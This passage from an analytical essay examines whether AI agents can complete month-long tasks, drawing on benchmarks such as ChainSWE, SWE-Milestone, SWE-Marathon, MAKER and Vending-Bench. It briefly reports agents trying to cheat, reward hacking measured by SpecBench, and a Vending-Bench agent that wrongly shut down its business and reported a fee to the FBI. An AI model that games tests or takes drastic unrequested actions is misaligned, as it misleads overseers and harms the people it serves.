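|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (b = 1) | 5.2 hours | 0.07% |
| Falling failure rate, as for agents (b = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 6% |
| Falling failure rate, as for people (b = 0.4) | 0.9 hours | 17% |
| METR's curve with k = 1 | 4 hours | 9% |

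Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which to use for much longer tasks. But "less than once in a thousand" is clearly at the pessimistic end of the range. The half-life model is more useful as a simple baseline than as a forecast for 167 hours.

The failure rate can fall over a long task even if agents don't get better as they work, because it averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 5 hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is 13 hours. A single half-life of 13 hours would give it about a 0.01% chance of finishing a 167-hour task, but its average chance is actually about 5%, because it still finishes one in ten of the easier tasks at that length. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks near its horizon look somewhat like this.

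The same effect might explain the difference between agents and people, because the human data mixes people of different ability. Alternatively, people may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes during a long task, which would matter more for month-long projects. METR's data doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

A falling success rate doesn't by itself show that an agent has trouble with long tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three possible causes of the decline.

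The simplest reason agents fail more often on longer tasks is that more steps have to succeed, even if each step is no harder. Researchers can measure this effect by testing an agent on each stage separately and multiplying the success rates.

A longer task may also have harder steps. A month-long invoicing project might involve tax rules that accountants interpret differently, while a repair that takes an afternoon does not. Researchers can control for this by comparing long and short tasks whose steps are equally hard for the same agent.

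Finally, the agent's own history may make later steps harder. Its transcript may become long and confusing, it may lose track of the goal, or its earlier changes may have damaged the code. Rerunning the same later step with a clean context or repaired code would test this. Only this cause makes the length of the work itself a problem for the agent.

Peng and colleagues propose a measure of how much the first calculation leaves unexplained. Researchers test the agent on each stage, starting from a point where all the earlier stages are complete, and multiply the results to get a predicted success rate for the whole task. They then let the agent attempt the whole task without interruption. The *horizon residual* is

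ln(predicted success / observed success)

Suppose a task consists of four repairs, and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. Its predicted success rate on the whole task is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. If it completed all four 41% of the time, the residual would be zero, and the number of repairs alone would explain why the whole task is harder than a single repair. A negative residual would mean that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it learned from one repair how to do the next.

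The residual can also show where the trouble appears. If the four repairs added 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 to the total, researchers would look at the third repair first. But the cause might be earlier, since damage from the first repair may not appear until the third.

A residual doesn't show why an agent does worse, and its value depends on how researchers divide the task. It is also hard to measure when success is rare. If researchers try each of the four repairs 50 times and the whole task 50 times, and the whole task succeeds only five times, the 95% range is roughly 0.5 to 2.3 by Peng and colleagues' approximation. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of successes on the whole task. Fifty attempts at a month-long project would cost about $12,500 even at the price of the gotree run.

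### Amount of work and depth of dependence

Peng and colleagues recommend describing a task by two numbers instead of a single length. *Work exposure* is the number of separate stages an agent has to get right. *Dependency depth* is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage builds on the one before. This depth is similar to the critical path, but it counts stages instead of hours.

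A hundred unrelated renamings have a work exposure of 100 and a depth of 1. Moving a program to a new database layout may involve only four stages: the layout, the storage code, the interface to other programs, and the programs that use it. But its depth is also 4, because each stage depends on the one before it.

The formula p^n accounts only for the amount of work, so it gives the 167 unrelated repairs and the invoicing program the same 19% chance of containing no mistakes. That is a misleading measure of success for the repairs, because an agent that gets 99% of them right would still complete about 165 on average, and the company could use every one. In the invoicing program, however, a mistake in the database layout can ruin work on the tax rules, the screens and the import tool.

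A mistake could spread much further in one 167-hour project than in another, even if both pass METR's rule against splittable tasks. This affects how we should interpret a one-month horizon.

### Models misled by their own errors

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of a model's history with a simple exercise. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or to know anything it hadn't been given.

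The main tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and didn't let them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistake by turn 15. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have to have been below about 95.5% per turn, but it was well above that on the first turn. Accuracy declined from turn to turn.

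To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which means the models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own.

Larger models could keep going for more turns, but they were just as prone to this effect. Models that reason before they answer largely escaped it and could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

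Current coding agents use reasoning models, so this weakness probably matters much less for them. The exercise also can't show how often it occurs in real projects, where a wrong answer can remain in a file as well as in the conversation.

### Agents working on their own code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of damaged code directly. It used 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains, nearly all of three bugs. The bugs in a chain come from the same project, concern overlapping parts of the code, and appear in the order in which the project's developers fixed them.

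Agents tried to fix each bug under three conditions. In the first, the code contained the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the other two, it contained the agents' own earlier changes, and the agents either started a new conversation for each bug or continued the old one. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own changes in a new conversation.

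The first bug in each chain was about equally hard under all three conditions, because agents hadn't changed anything yet. Success rates fell later in the chain. The next table gives the rates for the third bug.

| Model | Correct code | Own code, new conversation | Own code, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 28.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.0% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
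| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3% | 19.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 59.1% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.3% | 15.1% | 14.1% |

Harder bugs can't explain this, because the third bug was slightly easier than the first for every model when agents started from correct code. A very long run can't explain it either, because agents had at most 30 minutes for each bug.

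Among agents that kept their full transcript, Jin and colleagues counted 663 failures on the second and third bugs. In 318 of these, the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute all 318 to the agents' earlier changes. That is too strong, because an agent that fixes a bug 70% of the time will sometimes succeed on one attempt and fail on another by chance. The overall fall in success is better evidence that earlier changes cause later failures.

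The agent caused damage both by making unnecessary changes and by leaving out necessary ones. In one project, the developers changed four files to fix a bug. The agent also rewrote three unrelated files, and a later bug involved two of them. In another project, the developers changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned, so a later fix lacked something it needed. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one file, missing changes outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one.

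Counting some of these omissions as failures may be unfair. A bug report often doesn't mention the supporting changes that the developers made at the same time, so a careful engineer might have left them out too. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it affects only a small portion of the failures. That portion could be larger, given how common missing changes are.

The result for complete chains is surprisingly different. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own changes in new conversations. The 20% can serve as the predicted success rate in the horizon residual because it is how often agents passed every stage when each stage started from correct code. The residual is then ln(20/17), or only about 0.16.

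These results are compatible if most of the harm comes after an agent fails to fix a bug. An agent that has fixed every earlier bug is working on nearly correct code, so it does almost as well as it would on the developers' version. Once it has failed, it rarely recovers. GPT-5.5's figures imply that it fixed the third bug in at most about one in ten of the chains where it had failed at an earlier one.

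If only a perfect result counts, the spread of damage hardly matters, because one unrepaired failure is enough to make the project fail. The spread matters a great deal if the company can use a partly finished program, or if somebody will repair the faults later. Repairs take more effort as more work builds on the faulty part.

### Adding features to a growing program

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sequences of work with bigger steps. It divided parts of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes that adds a feature or achieves another clear goal. The average milestone involves 27 files. An agent works on the same code throughout, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on.

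Frontier models scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but when they had to build on their own work, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores combine how much of the new feature works with how little the agent has broken, and even a little breakage lowers them sharply. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 1% of the old ones would score about 37%. One early mistake can break many tests at once and lower the score of every later milestone. The share of milestones completed in full is a separate measure, and the highest in continuous work was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early.

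The detailed results suggest that agents kept their ability to write new code. They added features at a nearly steady rate, but their record of preserving old behaviour stopped improving. OpenHands' *EvoClaw*, an article about the benchmark under its original name, also argues that adding code is often easier than keeping the existing system working.

Earlier work on the same project also sometimes helped agents. In the middle of a project, they typically needed about 83% as many turns for a milestone as when they did it separately, because they already knew the code. Toward the end, they generally needed more turns than when they did the milestone separately, because they spent their time on accumulated faults.

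The decline happened within hours, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code averaging 2.7 hours per project. The harness kept the model's context at a manageable size throughout, so running out of context is unlikely to explain the decline.

### Attempts at whole projects

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, a range that includes the 167-hour working month. The tasks include rewriting Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers, in another programming language, and building a working copy of the chat program Slack. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with five attempts per task. Every combination had a success rate below 30%.

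Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens and a median of 7.6 million. Models wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest was text that the harness resent with every call, such as instructions and earlier test results, so a large token count is a poor measure of how much work an agent did.

Long attempts often contained a lot of repetition. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% in attempts with the least repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. Attempts that used the most tokens for their task succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for those that used the fewest. Repetition may have caused some of these failures, but an agent that is already stuck is also more likely to repeat itself.

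Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures on ten of the tasks. It attributed 42% to code that didn't work and 31% to running out of time. Agents had between two and ten hours per task and didn't know the limit, so some of them might have succeeded with more time. In another 15%, the agent had tried to cheat, and in most of the rest it had stopped too early. Almost all the failed attempts had some weakness in how the agent checked its own work.

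SWE-Marathon shows that agents from the first half of 2026 usually failed at projects of this size within a few hours. It can't show how many of these failures came from accumulated mistakes, because nobody tested the same agents on each stage separately.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are clearly better at continuous work, but the evidence that their own mistakes affect them less is mixed. On SWE-Milestone, Claude Sonnet's score rose from 15% to 30% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and Claude Opus's rose from 26% to 36%. The score of OpenAI's coding models rose from 13% with GPT-5.2-Codex to 29% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Gemini didn't improve between versions 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Since frontier models already scored over 80% on separate milestones, much of the improvement probably came from a smaller gap between separate milestones and continuous work.

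ChainSWE's results are less hopeful. Claude Opus 4.7 lost about 39% of its success rate when it had to build on its own earlier changes, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5 did. GPT-5.5 lost the least of any model when it kept its full transcript, but not when the harness summarised the transcript or other agents edited the files.

None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* does. In this benchmark, an agent writes a program and then extends it several times as new requirements arrive, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the agent has also solved all the earlier ones in that problem. GPT-6 Astra's best run solved 16.3%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5, a difference of three checkpoints. Claude Opus improved more, from 8.2% for version 4.7 to 14.3% for version 5.5.

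These figures are low partly because one early failure rules out passing any later checkpoint. They also don't include tests that start from correct code, so we can't tell whether the newer models cope better with earlier mistakes or just write better code. But they suggest that the latest models still find it very hard to extend their own programs without making any mistakes.

### What a fresh start leaves in place

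Dividing a project into short runs removes one source of trouble. A new agent doesn't see its predecessor's mistakes, so they can't mislead it the way errors misled the models in Sinha and colleagues' exercise. The new agent also can't get stuck in a loop that began hours earlier.

But the new agent still works on the same code. In ChainSWE, agents fixed 36.5% of bugs when they started a new conversation for each one, and 36.9% when they kept the old conversation. The difference was small because the damage was in the files. GPT-5.5 did better when it kept the conversation, with 46.8% against 42.2%, presumably because it could use what it had learned from earlier bugs.

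In p^n, n is therefore the number of steps in the whole project, however many agents share them. Handing the invoicing program to a new agent every eight hours only limits how much confusion can build up in any one agent's context, and n still includes every step in the 167 hours of work.

Suppose one agent designs a database that stores amounts as fractions of a euro instead of whole cents, which causes small rounding errors. A second agent writes tax rules to match the design, and a third builds the import tool the same way. Each agent stays coherent throughout its own run, and the parts fit together, but the totals are wrong. Starting twenty new agents won't correct them unless one of those agents checks the totals, and by then it may have to change the tax rules and the import tool as well as the database.

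## Why cheap checking makes long projects easier to divide

The rounding error in the invoicing program spread because nobody compared the totals with the right answers before other code depended on them. In many software projects, an agent can make such comparisons automatically after every change. It builds a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct results, then changes the code and runs the tests. If more tests pass than before and none has stopped passing, it keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

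This loop lets an agent make lasting progress without knowing much about the project. For example, the agent that added the French tax rules didn't know why an earlier agent had put the rates in a dated table. Suppose the earlier agent had left a test that recalculates an invoice from May. If its successor moved the rates back into the code, the test would fail within seconds and the harness could undo the change. A note in the progress file, by contrast, would help only if the successor read it and acted on it.

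A failing test also gives a newcomer a specific job, which is what helped players most in Ought's Relay experiment.

Greenblatt thinks this loop is the main reason agents do so well on large, easily checked software tasks. In the Redwood Research post, he explains that an agent can write its own tests, then spend a huge amount of time improving its program against them. The agent still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but it can usually correct these in later rounds. The loop works best when small changes can improve the program, faults are easy to see, and tests are easy to write and run. Since an agent can write bad tests, he suggests having several agents write them separately.

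### What one retry is worth

Let p be the chance that an agent gets a step right on one attempt, and let c be the share of mistakes that the tests catch. If the agent gets one retry after a failed test, the chance that the step ends up right is

p + (1 − p) × c × p

The first term covers steps that are right the first time. The second covers steps where the agent makes a mistake, a test catches it, and the retry succeeds. The results below are for the invoicing program, with 167 steps at 99% each.

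| Share of mistakes caught | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all 167 do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 90% | 99.89% | 83% |
| All | 99.99% | 98% |

The retries add very little work, because the agent would need only about two in the whole project. If tests catch 90% of mistakes, even unlimited retries would raise the 83% to only about 84%, because the tests miss nearly all the remaining mistakes.

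With perfect tests, a much weaker agent could also finish the project. An agent that gets only 90% of steps right has almost no chance without checks, but with three retries per step it would finish the project about 98% of the time.

These figures assume that failures are independent, so a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is often too optimistic, because an agent that misreads a tax law once may well misread it again. If only half of the retries succeeded, the chance of finishing the project with perfect tests would fall from 98% to 43%. An agent that misreads the law may also write a test based on the same misreading, and its wrong code would then pass.

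### A million steps without a mistake

Another way to check work is to do it several times and compare the results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this to an extreme with a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models working alone had mostly failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

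In MAKER, each agent makes one move. It receives only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several agents attempt the same move independently, and MAKER accepts the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes. With k = 3, the first three answers are enough if they match. If one of them is wrong, the right answer needs a lead of four votes to one.

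In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If each vote is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

GPT-4.1-mini, the small model in the experiment, got roughly one vote in 1,000 wrong when its answers were short. At that error rate, the system would have practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle with a single vote per move. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and every move was correct.

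The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. If the error rate stays the same, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the lead needed for a 95% chance of success from two votes to three. The million-step task therefore costs about 1,500 times as much, for 1,000 times as many steps.

Cutting the task into tiny steps keeps voting affordable. Two agents that each produced a long sequence of moves would agree only if every move matched. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 100 moves would about double the cost of a million-move task, and giving each agent 1,000 moves would multiply it by more than 10,000.

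Errors weren't completely independent even in this puzzle. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of faulty reasoning. This removed some of the mistakes that several agents shared.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, also finds that small steps and cross-checks can keep errors close to zero through a long chain. But it covers checks that are sound and excludes debates between agents, because an agent can be persuasive and wrong.

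The puzzle is very well suited to voting. The agents' instructions included a correct strategy, so none of them had to plan. Each move had one right answer, and the next agent needed to know only the positions of the 20 disks.

The invoicing program is different in all these respects. Two good import tools would differ on almost every line, so agents couldn't vote by matching their code, but they could run both tools on the same records and compare the results. If most agents misread a tax rule, more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. They have also started to let agents vote on how to divide a task, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

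### Greenblatt's estimate for easily checked software

In spring 2026, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that, as of 1 March, agents had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He assumed a good harness and a budget roughly equal to what a person would cost for the same work. He put this horizon at about 20 times the one on METR's tasks, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

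METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of his range. A horizon of three years, or about 6,000 working hours, would be 500 times METR's figure.

Part of his evidence comes from two software projects of the kind that would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and later gave the agents some reminders, and they did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs seemed to match or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features.

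This is impressive, but doing months of useful work on a larger project isn't the same as completing a months-long task. Greenblatt also didn't name the projects, so other people can't check his estimates. Agents did much worse on SWE-Marathon's projects, though they had at most ten hours for each.

Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of something like hours or days, depending heavily on the choice of tasks.

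That would be an unusually wide gap. On METR's curve with k equal to 1, the 90% horizon is a ninth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one year would have a 90% horizon of more than a month. If its 90% horizon were only two working days, k would have to be below 0.5. The agent would then fail at a tenth of two-day tasks, a quarter of month-long tasks and half of year-long tasks, so task length would be a rather poor guide to whether it succeeded. This fits Greenblatt's remark that the 50% figure mostly reflects some tasks being harder for agents than others, not random failures.

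Nobody seems to have published a review of this forecast yet. It will be hard to score, because a decade of work is about 20,000 hours, and researchers are unlikely to time people on tasks that long.

### Training or ease of delegation

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard explanation for why agents do well on tasks that are easy to check. Companies train models by rewarding good results, and this works best where good and bad results are easy to tell apart.

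Greenblatt accepts this explanation but adds that easy checking also helps during the run, because the agent can keep working until the tests pass. For some tasks, the company has answers it can use in training, but the agent can't check its own work. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more when the agent loses the ability to check than it drops further when the company can't check either. If so, training explains only the smaller part of the gap.

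In a reply to the Redwood Research post, the commenter who proposed the relay measure instead attributes most of the success on the very largest projects to how easy they are to delegate. A good test suite makes a project easier both to train on and to delegate, so we can't tell from success on such projects which explanation is right.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check but hard to delegate. Finding a much faster algorithm is one example, since a computer can measure its speed in seconds but the improvement may depend on a single insight. Agents should do well on such tasks if training is the main cause, and poorly if ease of delegation is. Tasks that are easy to delegate but hard to check, such as writing help pages for hundreds of screens, should give the opposite result. Researchers could also have newcomers take turns on the same projects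 as the agents, and see whether the agents' success depends more on relay length or on solo time.

Greenblatt tried one task that was easy to check but hard to delegate: having his agents improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimized. By his estimate, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, compared with months on the software projects. They mostly made small adjustments and were not good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. This favours the commenter's explanation, though it is only one task.

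Forecasts of agents' progress depend on which cause matters more. If it's training, agents may get much better at other work as companies find ways to reward that work in training. If it's ease of delegation, more training of the same kind won't help as much with projects that nobody can divide.

### Which month-long tasks divide well

Whether many short runs can complete a month-long task depends largely on how easy it is to check one part and how much a single idea has to shape the whole.

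| Task | Checking one part | Need for one shaping idea | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding an existing program | Very cheap | Low | Evidence from several projects |
| Searching for software flaws | Cheap if the search succeeds | Low | Mostly judgement |
| Building a distributed system | Difficult | High | Judgement |
| Research with costly experiments | Expensive | Moderate to high | Some evidence, mostly judgement |
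| Finding a hard proof | Cheap for each step, but not for the direction | Very high | Judgement |

The evidence is strongest for projects that rebuild existing software. The original gotree provided both a design and the correct output for any test, and the old version of Bun did the same for its port.

To search a photo viewer for flaws, twenty agents could each take part of the program and look for an image file that crashes it. Anyone can confirm a find by opening the file. But an agent that finds nothing hasn't shown that its part is safe, so there is no easy way to tell when the search is complete. An attack that combines several flaws also requires someone to see how they fit together. That such searches divide well is the commenter's judgement. Greenblatt says agents are quite good at this work, but he doesn't give his results.

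A distributed system runs on several computers at once, such as a payments database with copies on five servers. The database must never lose a payment or make one twice, even if a server fails. The program might pass a test 10,000 times and then fail because two messages arrived in an unusual order. Every part must also follow the same rule for deciding which copy is correct. Both problems support Greenblatt's doubts about building such systems through small improvements. But if the engineers use a well-known published design, the task becomes more like rebuilding.

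Testing changes one at a time takes too long when each experiment is slow. Suppose a company wants to improve how it trains a very large model, and each trial takes a week. Agents could run about four trials in a month, one after another. To test 167 changes in that time, they would have to put about 42 into each trial, and if the result was worse, they wouldn't know which change to undo.

Greenblatt says that machine-learning research at AI companies typically requires either checks that take a lot of resources or good judgement. The Salesforce agent's experiments are some evidence that agents can do this kind of work when they have a published result to aim for. Choosing a research question is harder to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter.

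If a mathematician writes a proof in a suitable formal language, checking every line can take almost no effort because a computer can do it. But a hundred correct lines may not help complete the proof, and no test shows that a proof is half finished, so agents can't tell which attempts to keep.

AI systems can evidently find some of the ideas that proofs need. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) mentions news of AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. But one agent may have found each idea in a single run, so these results don't show that agents could find such an idea by taking turns.

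### What tests miss

The retry calculation counts a step as right if it has no mistakes, but code that works can still be hard to change later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how large the difference between passing tests and being acceptable can be. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

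Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. Some of the agents' changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly fix the problem, so the tests had missed ordinary mistakes as well as poor design.

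METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. But the jobs were also small, and the human versions changed only about 17 lines on average. Poor design has much more time to cause trouble in a month-long project.

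Suppose an agent writes messy code that passes every test but lowers its accuracy from 99% to 95% per step for the second half of the invoicing program. With one retry and tests that catch 90% of mistakes, its chance of finishing without a mistake would fall from 83% to about 50%.

Tests may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as a program grows. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in coding agents, which means passing the tests without properly doing the job. Reward hacking was worse in larger programs, and among the worst tenth of cases its measure rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the relationship is loose. More capable models did this less, but they still did it.

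The likely reason is that connections between features multiply faster than tests of individual features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. In the invoicing program, the tax rules and the import tool might each pass their own tests but together produce wrong totals for an old invoice with a foreign tax rate. If this growth lowered the share of mistakes caught from 90% to 50%, the chance of completing all 167 steps correctly would fall from 83% to 43%.

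More tests of how features work together would help, but somebody also has to review the design, which requires understanding the program as a whole and usually takes a lot of effort. Greenblatt had to remind his agents to clean up their code, although he had already put this in their instructions, and the quality was still low. He has since developed methods that he thinks would have made most of the code acceptable, though some parts would probably still have been very poor.

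## What a one-month time horizon would and would not show

AI agents could reach a one-month time horizon even if no single agent ever works coherently for a month. They could also reach it and still be poor at jobs that actually last a month.

### When agents might reach a month

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In his later note for METR, Kwa gives the date as 2030 and counts both the date and the speed of the trend among the study's most important numbers.

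This forecast assumes that every doubling takes about the same time. If Cotra is right that most long software projects consist of shorter pieces, doublings should come faster once agents can handle the largest indivisible piece.

A simple model shows why. Suppose long projects split into pieces that would each take a person about 42 hours, a quarter of a working month. A month-long project has 4 pieces and a year-long project has 48. The agent can try each piece up to n times, and a check catches every failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing a project of m pieces is

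(1 − (1 − p)^n)^m

The table uses METR's curve with k = 1 to show the 50% time horizon an agent would need on single pieces to have an even chance of finishing the whole project.

| Attempts allowed per piece | Horizon needed for a month-long project | Horizon needed for a year-long project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 hours | 2,870 hours |
| 2 | 63 hours | 307 hours |
| 3 | 35 hours | 130 hours |
| 6 | 15 hours | 43 hours |

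With only one attempt, dividing the project doesn't help, because the agent has to get every piece right the first time. With six attempts, raising an agent's horizon on single pieces from 15 hours to 43 would take it from finishing month-long projects to finishing year-long ones. METR would record a twelvefold increase, although the horizon on single pieces had less than tripled.

The model favors agents because it assumes that dividing the project adds no work, that the check is perfect and, as in the earlier retry calculation, that failures are independent. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and one such piece would stop the whole project no matter how many attempts the agent had.

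Agents may reach a one-month time horizon early even if Cotra is wrong that long projects divide well. If they can now do tasks of about one work week, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the original range. Doubling times that kept shrinking as tasks grew from weeks to months would be better evidence for Cotra's claim than an early date, although faster AI research could have the same effect.

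Kwa sees a good argument that time horizon growth will eventually speed up, because a fully general AI would have no limit on the length of its tasks. But forecasts depend heavily on how much it speeds up. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months, and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings would then take 7/(1 − r) months in total, so the horizon would become infinite after 70 months if r is 0.9 and after 140 months if r is 0.95. Yet the first three doublings would take about 19 months in one case and 20 in the other, so it would be hard to distinguish the two from measurements over that period. Kwa reports that changing a similar parameter in the AI Futures timelines model can move the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

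### How little evidence there is about very long tasks

Kwa calls speculating about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught". One reason is that nobody has defined exactly which tasks the test should represent, so different reasonable choices could give quite different trends.

Long tasks are also scarce. The longest in the original study took about 30 hours, less than a fifth of a working month, and researchers estimated the length of 21 of the 169 tasks instead of timing people on them. Timing people on month-long tasks would be expensive. All the human attempts in the study took 2,529 hours in total, and three people finishing a single month-long task would need about 500 hours between them. Some attempts would probably fail, since only about half of those at tasks longer than a minute succeeded.

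Even an accurate one-month horizon would apply only to work similar to the tasks used to measure it. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer visually, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If that ratio held, an agent with a one-month horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of about two to four hours on visual ones.

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time is a good measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. The essay also argues that many real problems, unlike METR's tasks, are hard because nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like.

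Kwa and colleagues partly answer the second objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The trend may therefore hold for messier work, even if the horizons are shorter. But this is only weak evidence about month-long jobs, because even the messiest tasks in the study were self-contained.

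### Jobs that last months at any speed

Running a shop, operating a service, managing staff and negotiating a contract all take time because the agent has to wait for other people and events. A faster agent can finish a program sooner, but it still has to wait for a shop's customers. Splitting such a job among twenty agents doesn't shorten it either, since a shop's order for next week depends on this week's sales.

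*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a job of this kind. In the simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a helper to refill the machine. Each of these tasks is easy, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can keep doing them sensibly over a run of up to 2,000 messages.

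One person got through 67 days of the same simulation in five hours. By METR's method, this would be roughly a five-hour task, although a real machine would need attention for more than two months. We therefore can't infer from an agent's time horizon how long it can keep a business going.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the person. But its worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

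Most of the failures started with a small mistake about delivery times. On the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, the agent told its helper to stock the machine, but the goods sometimes arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have waited or checked again. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. An agent using o3-mini made the same mistake and later, for about 1,300 messages, wrote out its commands as text instead of executing them.

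### Whether memory limits explain the failures

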